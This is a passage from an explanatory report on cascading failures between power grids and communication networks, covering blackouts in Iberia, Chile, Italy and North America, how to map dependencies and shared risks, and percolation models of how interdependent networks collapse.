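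Albustami and Taha built a check that includes the missing relays. For each possible event, it calculates the voltage every relay would measure before slower controls could respond, and predicts which relays would trip next. In tests on four standard networks and a 2,000-node model that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to another trip within the relays' time window. This is good evidence that such a check can work, although they designed it after the blackout and tested it only in simulation.

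A real operator would also need the data. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) quotes the panel's complaint that plant owners had no recordings for some trips, so the panel could not find their cause. Investigators could not get this information in eleven months, so an operator could hardly have used it within minutes. Relay settings are easier to collect in advance, and for rooftop solar, an estimate of how many inverters trip at each voltage might be enough.

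Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents also works too slowly to warn of such a cascade. It counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds, and the voltage in Spain was above the threshold for 16 seconds. The oscillations violated none of the scale's criteria either, according to a section of the final report reproduced in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

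### Phones and the recovery in Iberia

The blackout also spread beyond the electricity system. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) reports that phone and internet connections failed across the peninsula, along with trains, traffic lights and cash machines. When the grid fails, a mobile mast with a battery works only until the battery runs down. Portugal needed up to 12 hours to restore power and Spain up to 16, which is a long time to run a mast on batteries alone.

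According to Power Magazine, communications failures then helped slow the grid's restoration. Voice systems failed at distribution companies and power plants, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. Engineers restarting a grid must coordinate closely to match generation to demand as they reconnect each area. The panel recommended that operators and key power plants have at least 24 hours of backup for phones and data links, independent of public telecom networks.

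This is the same kind of interdependence that delayed repairs at Rogers. It made the blackout longer, but none of the main causes the panel identified involves a telecom failure, and the grid collapsed within 90 seconds. An N-1 calculation would not reveal the problem because it tests whether the grid stays up, not how people would restart it.

### Chile, February 2025

Two months before the Iberian blackout, Chile lost its national grid after a fault in communications equipment. According to the grid operator's report, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), circuit breakers opened both circuits of a 500 kV line at 15:15:41 on 25 February, although the line itself had no fault. The line was carrying about 1,800 MW, roughly 16 percent of national demand.

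The line had *differential protection*, in which relays at the two ends use a communication channel to compare the current they measure. If the measurements differ, some current has leaked into a fault, and the relays disconnect the line. The main communications module had failed earlier, which disabled this protection in one set of relays on each circuit. A second set was still protecting the line over a backup channel.

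According to the line's owner, Interchile, the disabled relays tripped unexpectedly during an attempt to restore the channel and resynchronise them. Power surged onto parallel 220 kV lines, which disconnected after about a second of violent swings, splitting the grid in two. The southern part had too little generation and collapsed within about five seconds. The northern part had too much and lasted about four minutes, until high voltage caused one disconnection after another. The system lost all 11,066 MW of demand. pv magazine (2025) reports that the outage affected 14 of Chile's 16 regions and more than 90 percent of the population.

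The grid operator classified the event as a protection or control failure and traced it to the relays' control and communications scheme. When the operator issued its report three weeks later, Interchile was still investigating why the relays had tripped.

This case most closely resembles the router restart. Restoring a failed channel looks like an improvement if you check only the communications layer. A grid check that removed one circuit at a time would not have covered the loss of both. A joint check could have shown that the same protective function was about to return on both circuits, and that a false trip would cut 1,800 MW. The owner could then have blocked the first set of relays from opening the breakers during the repair, since the second set was still working.

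But a joint check of the repair would not have fixed the grid's response to losing the line. Once the breakers opened, the failure spread through the electricity system's own lines, generators and automatic controls. According to Peña, Chile's regulator later brought charges against the grid operator's board and eight electricity companies, and the operator commissioned academics to study how the failure had spread.

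### Italy, September 2003

Network theorists often cite the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as an example of a loop between two layers. In their account, power stations shut down, communication equipment that relied on them failed, and more power stations shut down as a result. The idea inspired an influential percolation model of coupled networks. The official investigation gives a different explanation of the collapse.

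At 3:01 a.m., electricity jumped from the Lukmanier line in Switzerland to a tree, and the line disconnected. Its load moved to other lines and overloaded the nearby San Bernardino line, which could tolerate the overload for about 15 minutes. Attempts to reconnect the Lukmanier line failed because the *phase angle*, the difference in timing between the voltages at its two ends, was too large.

At 3:11 a.m., the Swiss control centre phoned the Italian control centre in Rome and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW. The Italian operators did so by 3:21 a.m., but the reduction was too small. At 3:25 a.m., the San Bernardino line, probably sagging from the heat, also discharged to a tree and disconnected. The remaining lines into Italy overloaded and disconnected about 12 seconds later. Italy's grid ran on its own for two and a half minutes before it collapsed.

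UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout: the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the overload, unstable phase angles and falling voltage in Italy, and how companies maintained the land under their lines. The failure of a telecom network isn't one of them. Italian power plants shut down because of low voltage, low frequency, hot exhaust gases and other problems in the plants.

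The timing also counts against the loop. Telecom equipment would have had to lose power, stop working and cause more power plants to fail within a few minutes. Any site with a working backup battery would probably have lasted longer. Telecom failures may well have occurred during the blackout, which lasted until 9:40 p.m. in Sicily, and could have slowed the recovery. That would resemble the loop in Iberia, where communications mattered after the collapse. The official explanation does not support the stronger claim that such a loop caused the collapse.

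The communication problem in Italy was between people. The Swiss operators did not know about the 15-minute limit. After the same two lines failed in 2000, Switzerland, France and Italy had agreed to fax each other in an emergency, but the Swiss control centre neither faxed nor phoned the French operator. The better remedy was to shut down the pumps at Italian hydroelectric storage plants. The pumps were using about 3,500 MW, more than ten times the reduction the Swiss requested.

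UCTE found that the grid had met the N-1 rule before the first line failed, because operators could have used the pumps to relieve the overload. Compliance therefore depended on a single operator in Switzerland making the right request in time, and no formal agreement covered the pumps. UCTE saw no fundamental deficiency in the rules, while Modern Power Systems (2004) reported that the findings had raised doubts about how operators applied N-1. The second view seems fairer, since a countermeasure should count only if operators can carry it out within the time limit.

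UCTE recommended that operators agree on that time limit, share more live data and include phase angles and voltage stability in their routine calculations. These changes would all improve the grid's own check without requiring a model of a telecom network.

### North America, August 2003

Six weeks earlier, on 14 August 2003, a blackout had cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working that afternoon without its operators noticing. Over the next two hours, several high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators saw no alarms and believed their grid was in good order, so they did not act in time to stop the overloads from spreading.

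The N-1 rule gave little protection here because operators can't restore a safety margin they don't know they have lost. The software failure removed the warning that could have led people to intervene, though it did not disconnect any lines. An AI agent or a risk checker that relied on the same data would have misjudged the state of the grid in the same way. Before approving an action, a checker should therefore confirm that its measurements are recent and that the alarms still work.

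The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reviewed the Italian and North American blackouts and found that in both, a minor event such as contact with a tree combined with other problems, such as unavailable equipment, and led to a very large failure.

### Which failures needed a joint check

The failure in Chile is the strongest evidence for a joint check of an action before it runs, because work on a communication channel apparently disconnected a power line. In Iberia, a joint check of transmission, distribution and power plants would have shown more of the risk of raising the voltage. But better monitoring of transmission voltage and faster control of the shunt reactors might alone have been enough to prevent the collapse.

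The Italian collapse was a cascade within the grid, though it crossed national borders and company boundaries. Checking the time limit on the overloaded line and whether the countermeasure was large enough would have caught it. In North America, a failure in control software let a cascade within the grid continue. Here too, operators needed working alarms and current data more than a model of another infrastructure.

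## Mapping what depends on what

A joint check can follow only the dependencies that somebody has recorded. A *dependency map* is a set of these records. In Chile, for example, a checker could have detected the danger only if its data showed that protection for both circuits depended on the same communications module. Xing and Lin list dependency mapping among the open research problems for reliable AI agents, although much of the work is ordinary record keeping.

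### How to build a map

Start by listing the components of each layer, such as its cables, routers, substations and databases. For each component, record everything it needs in order to work, how long it can last without each of those things, and what could replace them. For the router and substation in the opening example, the records might look like this, with invented times and dates:

| Component | What it needs | How long it lasts without it | Replacement | Owner and date of record |
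|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Power from the substation | 8 hours, on battery | Portable generator | Telecom company, March 2026 |
| Substation's remote controls | The link through the router | No time at all | Staff at the site, after a 50-minute drive | Grid company, June 2024 |
| Engineers' remote access to the router | The router itself | No time at all | Mobile connection from another company | Telecom company, March 2026 |

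The survival times show which dependencies matter for a particular action. The substation's remote controls have no survival time, so even a four-minute restart matters. If the grid company instead cut the router's power for an hour, the battery would cover the gap, though it would not last through a blackout as long as the one in Iberia.

Banerjee and colleagues propose writing each component's needs as a statement with "and" and "or", because a plain list doesn't work well when a component has backups. For example, a router might work if it has cooling and either mains power or a charged battery. Graham, Webster and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, use a version with three states: failed, degraded and fully working. This suits the substation, which would still carry power without its control link.

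As the Rogers outage showed, the map should also cover the tools people use to watch and repair each component, such as management networks, alarms, staff phones and electronic door locks.

The map should also include AI agents and the models, software and data they use. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that these can spread failures along paths that a purely physical map doesn't show. If a grid company and a water company both rely on the same model, one faulty update could affect both, even if no cable or pipe connects them.

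Each record needs a date, because records go out of date, and an owner who can correct it. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose automating this record keeping for AI agents in financial firms. Their software would scan an agent's configuration files after every change and record its model, its tools and the systems it depends on. If one of those systems is not in the inventory, a person reviews the agent. This would keep the map current, but the scan finds only dependencies that somebody has declared.

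### Backups that share a risk

Suppose a hospital buys internet links from two companies, and each link is down 0.1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both links are down together one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about 32 seconds a year. But the two links may run through the same fibre duct. If damage to the duct causes all their failures, both are down together 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, which is a thousand times as long.

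Even a small shared cause greatly increases the time that both links are down. If each link is down for a share *q* of the time, and a common cause has cut both for a share *c*, then both are down about *c* + (*q* − *c*)² of the time, provided their other failures are independent. When the duct causes only a tenth of each link's downtime, *c* is 0.0001, and the hospital is without both links for about a hundred times as long as it would be if all their failures were independent.

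Network engineers use the term *shared-risk link group* for a set of links that one physical failure can cut. The "and" and "or" statements make such groups easier to spot. For example, "link A and the duct, or link B and the duct" simplifies to "the duct, and either link A or link B", which makes it obvious that the duct has no backup.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, define an index for this problem. It applies to two paths that share no network or internet link:

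index = total weight of the physical resources that both paths use ÷ total weight of the resources that either path uses

The weights reflect how hazardous each resource is. If two paths use five resources each and share only the duct, the index is 1/9 with equal weights. If the duct is four times as hazardous as each of the other resources, the index is 4/12, or 1/3. A customer normally can't calculate the index, because carriers keep their cable routes private.

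Sahoo and Acharya therefore looked for public signs of shared risk. They found that two operators in the same region typically listed some of the same buildings as places where they connect to other networks, while operators in different regions typically shared none. One campus in Marseille housed 18 operators, which makes 153 pairs sharing that site. Sharing a building exposes both operators to a fire there, but it doesn't prove that a given customer's traffic passes through it.

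A study of 68 undersea cable systems on 12 intercontinental routes found that between 31 and 100 percent of cable pairs, depending on the route, had landing points in the same coastal zone, with a radius of 25 kilometres. Ten of the eleven cable pairs damaged together in 2024 shared a zone. This result is less impressive because every pair on two of the routes shares a zone, so a shared zone can't be used to separate risky pairs from safe ones there.

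Backups can still help when networks share a risk. Lang, Roughan and Ye (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model*, modelled the long-distance networks of six Australian providers. They found 51 shared-risk groups, nine of which would affect all six providers, and tested every failure of one or two groups. Internet exchanges, where providers pass traffic to one another, helped avoid 86 percent of the disconnections. Tasmania remained vulnerable because all the networks there use the same few paths. The 86 percent figure may be too high because the model includes some links that providers had only planned and assumes that traffic can use any path that physically exists.

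*Survivable Paths in Multilayer Networks* (2013) shows that backup paths can work even when every pair shares a fibre. Suppose path A uses fibres 1 and 2, path B uses fibres 2 and 3, and path C uses fibres 1 and 3. Any single cut stops two paths but leaves the third working. A map should therefore record which fibres each path uses, because marking the paths only as "shared" would not show that one of them survives any single cut.

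### Where the records come from

**Design records** can show ducts, spare cables and other things that normally carry no traffic. But they describe what a company planned or once built, and they can leave out temporary repairs. Their detail also varies. Among the maps Lang and colleagues collected, Telstra's showed only the eight state and territory capitals, while the academic network's included 33 regional sites.

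**Traffic traces** show which systems exchange data, including through connections that nobody documented. They miss backups that were idle during the recording, and they don't show which duct a signal travels through. Sahoo and Acharya tested whether routing data could reveal shared physical damage by looking for networks whose routes disappeared within the same minute during known cable failures in 2024. None of the 12 pairs they expected to match did, yet matches appeared 44 percent of the time when they shifted the data at random. The actual disruption was spread out over time, and two cable failures in the Baltic were about 18 hours apart. They rejected the test, and their result is a reason not to read too much into alarms that coincide.

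**Past incidents** are the best proof that a dependency exists, and they can reveal human reactions that no diagram includes. But they cover only what has already failed, and the company may have rebuilt the system since.

**Deliberate fault injection** means switching off a component on purpose to see what else stops. It can reveal dependencies that nobody suspected, but it can't be used for failures that are too dangerous to cause, such as the loss of Facebook's whole backbone. It also misses slow effects. A mobile mast with a four-hour battery will keep working through a one-hour power cut. Testers are also limited to components they control, so a telecom company can't switch off another company's substation.

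### Why loops matter

Calculating how a failure spreads is simple if the map has no loops. You can list the components so that each one comes after everything it needs, then work through the list once. Narayanan and Nagaraj use this method for AI agents. Their graph has an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. When an agent fails its behavioural test, the method blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. They prove that these dependents are exactly the *blast radius*, the set of components that the failure could harm. In a simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running.

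Power and telecom components can't be listed in order of dependence, because the router and the substation need each other. A checker has to start with the initial failure, update every component and repeat until nothing changes. Banerjee and colleagues review several models that work this way. They also review one by Rosato and colleagues in which telecom equipment fails if its local power supply drops below 75 percent of normal, but telecom failures never affect the grid, so the model can't follow a failure from a router to a substation.

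A loop can also make the total harm larger. Gas and electricity are a good example. *Resilience assessment and planning in power distribution systems* (2023) notes that gas processing plants and electric compressor stations, which push gas through pipelines, rely on the power network. Gas-fired power stations in turn need the gas. Suppose a storm removes 10 percent of the power supply, and each loss of power comes back through the gas network as a further loss 40 percent as large. The total loss is then:

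10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 percent

A calculation that ignores the loop gives 10 percent. If each loss came back at full size, supply would keep falling until something broke the loop. Real networks are less regular than this because they have backups and their equipment often fails only past a certain limit.

Loops can also keep a system from recovering. If neither the router nor the substation can work without the other, the pair is stable both when working and when failed. Once both have failed, repairing one won't get the system running unless someone supplies power or control from outside. The map should therefore mark every battery, generator and manual control that could break the loop.

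Narayanan and Nagaraj recognise that real agents often form loops, for example when an agent corrects its own work. To keep the graph free of loops, they make a separate copy of the agent for each round, and each copy feeds the next up to a fixed limit. This is reasonable for software because the program that runs the agents can stop them at the limit.

A gas network and a power grid keep affecting each other after three rounds of feedback, so a calculation that stops there underestimates the total loss. In the example above, the error is small because three rounds capture 16.2 of the 16.7 percent. But if each loss came back 95 percent as large, an initial loss of 1 percent would grow to 20 percent, and three rounds would capture only 3.7 of that 20. A simulator that limits how many steps a failure can travel can underestimate losses in the same way.

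Their blocking rule would also need changes before use on infrastructure. It blocks an agent if anything upstream has failed, even if another source could take over. Power and telecom loops connect so many components that the rule might block nearly everything. Adding survival times and "or" statements would help a checker separate real threats from failures that a backup can handle.

### How much harm a single-layer calculation leaves out

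Most measurements come from studies of natural hazards, where a map of the flood or storm clearly identifies the initial failures. *A generalized natural hazard risk modelling framework for infrastructure failure cascades* (Mühlhofer, Koks and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source model of this kind. In a test on Hurricane Michael, which struck the United States in 2018, the model reproduced important features of how failures spread among six infrastructure networks.

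*Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2024) simulated 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. Cascades accounted for 64 to 89 percent of service disruptions. In nearly three out of four events, the disruption spread beyond the area the flood or storm hit.

*Understanding cascading risks through real-world interdependent urban infrastructure* (Brunner, Peer and colleagues, 2024) models how a coastal flood would affect electricity, water and wastewater services in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the model, a flood of a size expected about once in ten years reached 3,639 homes and businesses, but 11,499 lost at least one service. Counting only the flooded properties would leave out 68 percent of those affected.

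Cascades added much less in the study by Graham and colleagues, who simulated extreme weather on a standard test grid with a communication network. In their four scenarios, cascades raised the number of affected components from 158 to 179, from 111 to 129, from 90 to 111 and from 68 to 93.

| Study | What it counted | Share that cascades added |
|---|---|---|
| Mühlhofer and colleagues, 700 floods and cyclones | Service disruptions | 64–89% |
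| Brunner and colleagues, one flood in Christchurch | Properties that lost at least one service | 68% |
| Graham and colleagues, four weather scenarios | Affected power and communication components | 12–27% |

The figures from Graham and colleagues are low partly because their initial failures already included components of both networks in the affected area. A check of the grid alone would have missed more. The result suggests that good location data can be used to identify much of the harm before anyone simulates a cascade.

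The Christchurch figure has the opposite problem as a measure of single-layer checks, because it includes failures that spread within one network. For example, a flooded substation can cut power to dry homes, which the electricity company could predict by itself. In the study's breakdown, 6,223 properties lost electricity and another 5,276 kept it but lost water, wastewater or both, so an electricity-only check would have missed about 46 percent of the affected properties. That share may still overstate the case for a joint check, since a water company could have predicted some of those losses from its own flooded pumps.

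Brunner and colleagues also assumed that any flooding would disable a component, and their map has no loops. The indirect share eventually fell as sea levels rose in their scenarios, because the water reached more of the properties directly.

*Convex Relaxations of Maximal Load Delivery for Multi-contingency Analysis* (2021) presents a method for jointly calculating how much gas and electricity the two networks could still deliver after many components have failed, subject to the physics of both. Running the calculation with and without the links between the networks would show how much harm separate calculations miss. Higher prices can also be a harm. During a cold snap in New England in 2004, gas prices rose to nearly ten times their normal range, and electricity prices surged as well.

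Ignoring dependencies can make even a well-protected service look safer than it is. *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* (2026) modelled recovery after a disaster, giving hospitals and financial institutions priority for electricity and computing power. In the model, they could return to full function only when their dependencies on other facilities were left out.

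These shares should not be applied directly to an AI agent's actions, because a flood damages many components at once and restarting a router stops only one. The share could be near zero for most restarts and very high for the few that cut a vital link.

### Finding gaps and filling them

A map is probably incomplete if a component fails and nothing on the map explains why. Other signs of a gap are a router with no listed power supply and a backup link with no recorded route. In Iberia, the partly unexplained rise in net demand suggested that data was missing on rooftop solar. After each outage or planned test, engineers should compare what stopped with what the map predicted.

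Comparing two sets of records can also give a rough estimate of how many dependencies both missed. Suppose design records contain 80 dependencies, incident reports contain 30, and 20 appear in both. The design records then include two thirds of the dependencies in the incident reports. If they cover the same share of all dependencies, the total is about 120. The two sources together list 90, so about 30 are probably missing. The true number may be higher, because both sources tend to include the most obvious dependencies.

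Often another company holds the missing data and has good reason to keep it private, since a detailed map could help an attacker. It may be enough for the hospital to ask its carriers to confirm in writing that its two links share no duct, building or power supply, without saying where the cables run. The hospital should also ask for notice if either carrier moves a link. Sahoo and Acharya suggest using public evidence to decide where such confirmation would be most useful. If the state holds the data, an agency could run the check itself and return only the answer, though the company then couldn't check the map for errors.

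Models can fill some of the remaining gaps. *Dependent Infrastructure Service Disruption Mapping (DISruptionMap)* (2024) uses expert knowledge to estimate how likely one disruption is to cause another. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) starts with dependencies between types of equipment and searches for the combination of failures that would do the most harm. *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms* uses synthetic power and water networks for the city of Phoenix. Synthetic networks are useful for testing a method, but they can't show which router a real substation relies on.

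Lang and colleagues had no exact cable routes, so they inferred them from roads, railways and maps of undersea cables. Where a route was unclear, they made two versions of the model, one in which the link had its own route and one in which it shared a known route. Both versions gave largely the same results. A checker can also test a proposed action in two such versions. If the action looks safe in one and dangerous in the other, the company should find out the true route before going ahead.

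## Measuring how close coupled networks are to collapse

*Percolation*, the mathematics of how much of a network stays connected as it loses parts, gives a way to estimate how much more damage a system of coupled networks could take before it collapses. A dependency map doesn't show this, though it can show which components an action might stop. Two coupled networks that have each lost a third of their components may be able to lose many more, or one more small failure may make both collapse completely.

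### Percolation on one network

The theory usually starts with a *random network*, in which every pair of nodes (routers or substations, for example) has the same small chance of being linked. The average number of links per node is the *average degree*, *k*. Suppose random failures leave a share *p* of the nodes intact. The remaining nodes split into clusters, and if *p* is high enough, one cluster, the *giant component*, still holds a sizeable share of the whole network. The theory counts a node as working only if it belongs to the giant component, because a router that can reach only three neighbours is of little use.

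Let *P* be the giant component's share of all the original nodes. To belong to it, a node must have survived, which has probability *p*, and at least one of its links must lead to the giant component. In a large random network, the number of such links follows a Poisson distribution with mean *kP*, so the chance of having none is exp(−*kP*). This gives:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))

*P* is on both sides because each node's membership depends on its neighbours' membership. *P* = 0 is always a solution. For small *P*, the right-hand side is about *pkP*, so a positive solution exists only if *pk* is greater than 1. The *collapse threshold*, the surviving share below which the giant component vanishes, is therefore 1/*k*. A network with *k* = 4 collapses at *p* = 0.25, after losing three quarters of its nodes. The giant component shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* approaches the threshold, so there is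 some warning before collapse.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) extended the theory to pairs of networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each node in network A has one partner in network B, chosen at random, and fails if its partner fails. To keep working, a substation and its partner router each need the other to work and a link to the giant component of their own network.

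Suppose both networks have *k* = 4 and failures remove 40 percent of A's nodes, so p = 0.60. A breaks up, and its giant component holds 52.7 percent of the original nodes. The partners of all A's nodes outside this component then fail in B. Because B has different links, these failures also cut off some B nodes whose partners in A were still connected, and only 43.4 percent of B's nodes remain. The partners of the cut-off nodes then fail in A, which breaks up A further. The table shows the cascade for this case and for a slightly smaller initial loss, calculated with the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues.

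| Step | Network that breaks up | Working share if p = 0.65 | Working share if p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 58.8% | 52.7% |
| 2 | B | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| 3 | A | 48.5% | 39.1% |
| 4 | B | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| 8 | B | 46.1% | 29.8% |
| 12 | B | 46.0% | 22.1% |
| 14 | B | 46.0% | 11.4% |
| 15 | A | 46.0% | 0% |

### Deriving the threshold

When the cascade stops, a working node must have survived the initial failures and must have a link to the working part of each network. The two sets of links are independent, so the factor in brackets applies twice. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, proved the general rule for *n* fully coupled random networks with the same average degree:

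P = p(1 − exp(−kP))ⁿ

With *n* = 1, this is the formula for a single network. To find the threshold for *n* = 2, write *u* for *kP* and rearrange:

pk = u / (1 − exp(−u))²

The right-hand side is very large when *u* is close to zero and when *u* is large, so it has a minimum in between. If *pk* is below that minimum, no positive *u* solves the equation and the pair collapses. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(*u*) = 1 + 2*u*, which has the positive solution *u* = 1.2564. Substituting this value gives *pk* = 2.4554, so the threshold is:

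p = 2.4554/k

The working share just before collapse is *u*/*k*, or 1.2564/*k*. With *k* = 4, the pair collapses at p ≈ 0.61, and its working share drops from about 31 percent straight to zero. A single network has no such jump because its minimum is at *u* = 0.

Coupled systems collapse more easily as more networks are added. The same calculation for three networks gives a threshold of about 3.09/*k*, or 0.77 when *k* = 4. Gao and colleagues found that the threshold is the same whether the networks depend on one another in a chain, a star or a tree. A closed loop is far more fragile if nodes are partnered at random, because a failure that travels around the loop returns to a different node from the one where it started. In such a loop of million-node networks, roughly 14 random failures would be enough to stop nearly everything.

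### What a single-layer check would report

Suppose the operator of network A is considering an action that would disable another 5 percent of its nodes. The table compares the result for A alone with the result for the coupled pair, again with *k* = 4.

| Change in surviving share *p* | Giant component of A alone | Working share of the coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 87% to 82% | 84% to 78% |
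| 0.65 to 0.60 | 59% to 53% | 46% to 0% |

In both cases, a single-layer check would show a loss of five or six percentage points, with A still far above its own threshold of 0.25. This would be correct for A's own links, but in the second case the action would destroy both networks.

The harm an action can do therefore depends on the state of the whole system when it runs, and that harm can increase suddenly. A score based on past success, like Rogers's, can't reflect this. A checker should use current data from both layers to estimate the remaining margin before collapse each time, even if the same action was harmless last week.

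Live data from one layer could still suggest that some of its nodes depend on something outside the operator's model. At p = 0.65, a model of A alone predicts that 59 percent of nodes are working, but the operator would find only 46 percent working.

### Partial coupling and backups

Real networks are rarely coupled so completely. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only some nodes in each network depend on the other, and found that weak enough coupling makes the decline gradual. For example, if every node in B depends on A and the two networks have the same average degree, the collapse is abrupt only when more than about 21 percent of A's nodes depend on B. At that boundary, with *k* = 4, network B collapses at p ≈ 0.46 instead of 0.61.

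Backups may therefore help the whole network as well as the nodes that have them. Giving enough routers a second power supply could turn a sudden collapse into a slow one. But as batteries run down during a long blackout, the share of dependent nodes rises, so a system that would have declined gradually in the first hour might collapse abruptly in the eighth. The model doesn't include time, so it can't predict when this would happen.

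The amount of coupling that makes collapse abrupt also depends on the network's geometry. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaced random networks with square lattices, in which each node connects only to its nearest neighbours but can have a partner anywhere. Any coupling above zero then made the collapse abrupt. The 21 percent boundary therefore applies to random networks and shouldn't be used as a safety limit.

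Links between two networks can also make them more robust. When an airport closes, for example, passengers may be able to take a train to another one. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (Hu, Ksherim and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes these connectivity links from dependency links, which weaken the pair. If the networks depend on each other completely, adding connectivity links between them has the same effect as raising the average degree within each. An average of one such link per node would lower the threshold in the *k* = 4 example from 0.61 to 0.49.

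Hu and colleagues also found that networks with partial dependency and a few connectivity links can collapse in two stages. In one example, the working share dropped sharply at p ≈ 0.66, then declined smoothly to zero at p ≈ 0.56. A system that has survived one sudden drop may still be heading for complete failure.

### Which nodes depend on which

In a single network, a few highly connected hubs usually make random failures less harmful. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make them more harmful in coupled networks whose nodes are paired at random. A hub may depend on a node with only one link, and when that link fails, the hub fails too.

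In real networks, hubs are more likely to depend on other hubs. In *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes*, Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich (2010) studied the extreme case in which partners always have the same number of links. For two random networks with an average of 3 links per node, this matching lowered the threshold from about 0.82 to 0.65. The collapse was still abrupt, except in networks with extremely uneven numbers of links.

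Nodes with a single link are a particular weakness. *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2011) compared random networks with networks in which every node has the same number of links. The networks with equal numbers of links were much more robust because none of their nodes relied on one link. A company could check its own dependency map for this weakness, for example a major router powered by a substation at the end of a single line.

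How abruptly coupled networks collapse also depends on whether they connect the same places. Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, separated the links that two networks share from those that only one has. The decline is smooth if the shared links dominate and abrupt, even in networks of limited size, if the others do. A cascade needs nodes that are connected in one network but separated in the other. When two nodes are linked in both networks, losing other nodes is less likely to separate them in only one.

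Radicchi tested the method on networks of human proteins and of nerve cells in the worm *C. elegans*, and found smooth declines. A review, *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (2016), reports that the network of air routes between major US airports also seems to decline smoothly. None of these systems is a pair of infrastructures in which one supplies the other with power or control.

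This result seems to conflict with the advice to avoid shared ducts and bridges. Running fibre along a power line makes the two networks more alike, which should soften a cascade after random node failures, but it also means that one storm can cut both. Radicchi's model covers only the first effect because it removes nodes, not cable routes, so a checker has to consider the second as well.

### The distance between partners

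A substation usually supplies nearby routers. In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) studied how this closeness affects a collapse by coupling two square lattices and limiting how many lattice steps apart interdependent nodes could be.

| Maximum distance between partners | Threshold | Kind of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.593 | Gradual, as in one lattice |
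| About 8 steps | 0.738 | Changes from gradual to abrupt |
| Unlimited | 0.683 | Abrupt |

At distance zero, the lattices lose the same nodes and neither does further damage to the other. The lattices are most fragile at an intermediate distance. Random failures sometimes leave a hole where many neighbouring nodes are missing. If partners are very close together, most of the nodes that depend on the missing ones are already inside the hole. If partners are far apart, the damage spreads thinly across the whole lattice. At an intermediate distance, the damage falls just beyond the edge of the hole, so the hole grows until it covers the whole lattice. In simulations with maximum distances of 8 and 16, removing one more node sometimes caused complete collapse.

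Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, describe conditions under which coupled lattices survive scattered failures but collapse if someone removes all the nodes within a small circle. The smallest radius that causes collapse doesn't grow with the size of the lattices, so in a large enough system the damage needed is a negligible share of the nodes. A checker that measures only the percentage of nodes an action would disable could miss this danger, so it should also consider whether those nodes are close together.

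The figure of eight steps can't be converted into a safe distance in kilometres for a real network, because it comes from a square lattice and power lines and cables don't form one. The finding that an intermediate distance can be worse than a long one is more likely to apply to real networks, though this still depends on how strongly distant nodes affect one another.

### The plateau before collapse

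In the cascade that began at p = 0.60, the damage slows down before it speeds up. The working share falls by 9.3 percentage points between the first and second steps, but by only 1.4 between the seventh and eighth. The losses then grow again, and seven steps later nothing is left. This slow period is called the *plateau*. An operator watching the size of the losses might reasonably conclude at step 8 that the cascade was dying out.

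Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, explained the plateau using the *branching factor*, the average number of new failures that each failure causes in the next round. At first the networks are well connected and the branching factor is below one. Each failure leaves them a little less connected, so the next one does more harm. When the branching factor reaches one, the number of failures per round stays roughly constant. The failures may then die out by chance, or continue until the factor rises above one and the networks collapse rapidly.

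At the threshold, the length of the plateau grows with the cube root of the number of nodes, so a network a thousand times larger has a plateau about ten times as long. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) derives the chance that a failure at the threshold leads to collapse, which depends on the cube of the number of nodes that fail first, divided by the size of the network. A network a thousand times larger therefore needs an initial failure only ten times larger to face the same risk.

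### Could the plateau serve as a warning?

In the worked example, the ratio of each loss to the previous one would be a better warning than the losses themselves. In the harmless cascade (starting at p = 0.65), the ratio levels off at about 0.5. In the fatal one, it climbs from 0.47 to 0.96 by step 8, while the losses are still shrinking, and passes 1 at the next step. But these calculations describe very large networks. In smaller ones, random variation would make the ratio hard to interpret, and near the threshold a steady ratio of 1 can precede either survival or collapse.

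The ratio can also miss a collapse that spreads from a hole. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) found that when partners are within a limited distance, a slow branching phase comes first but would not bring the system down on its own. The system collapses because of the hole that grows afterward. An alarm set for when the branching factor reaches one might not go off in time.

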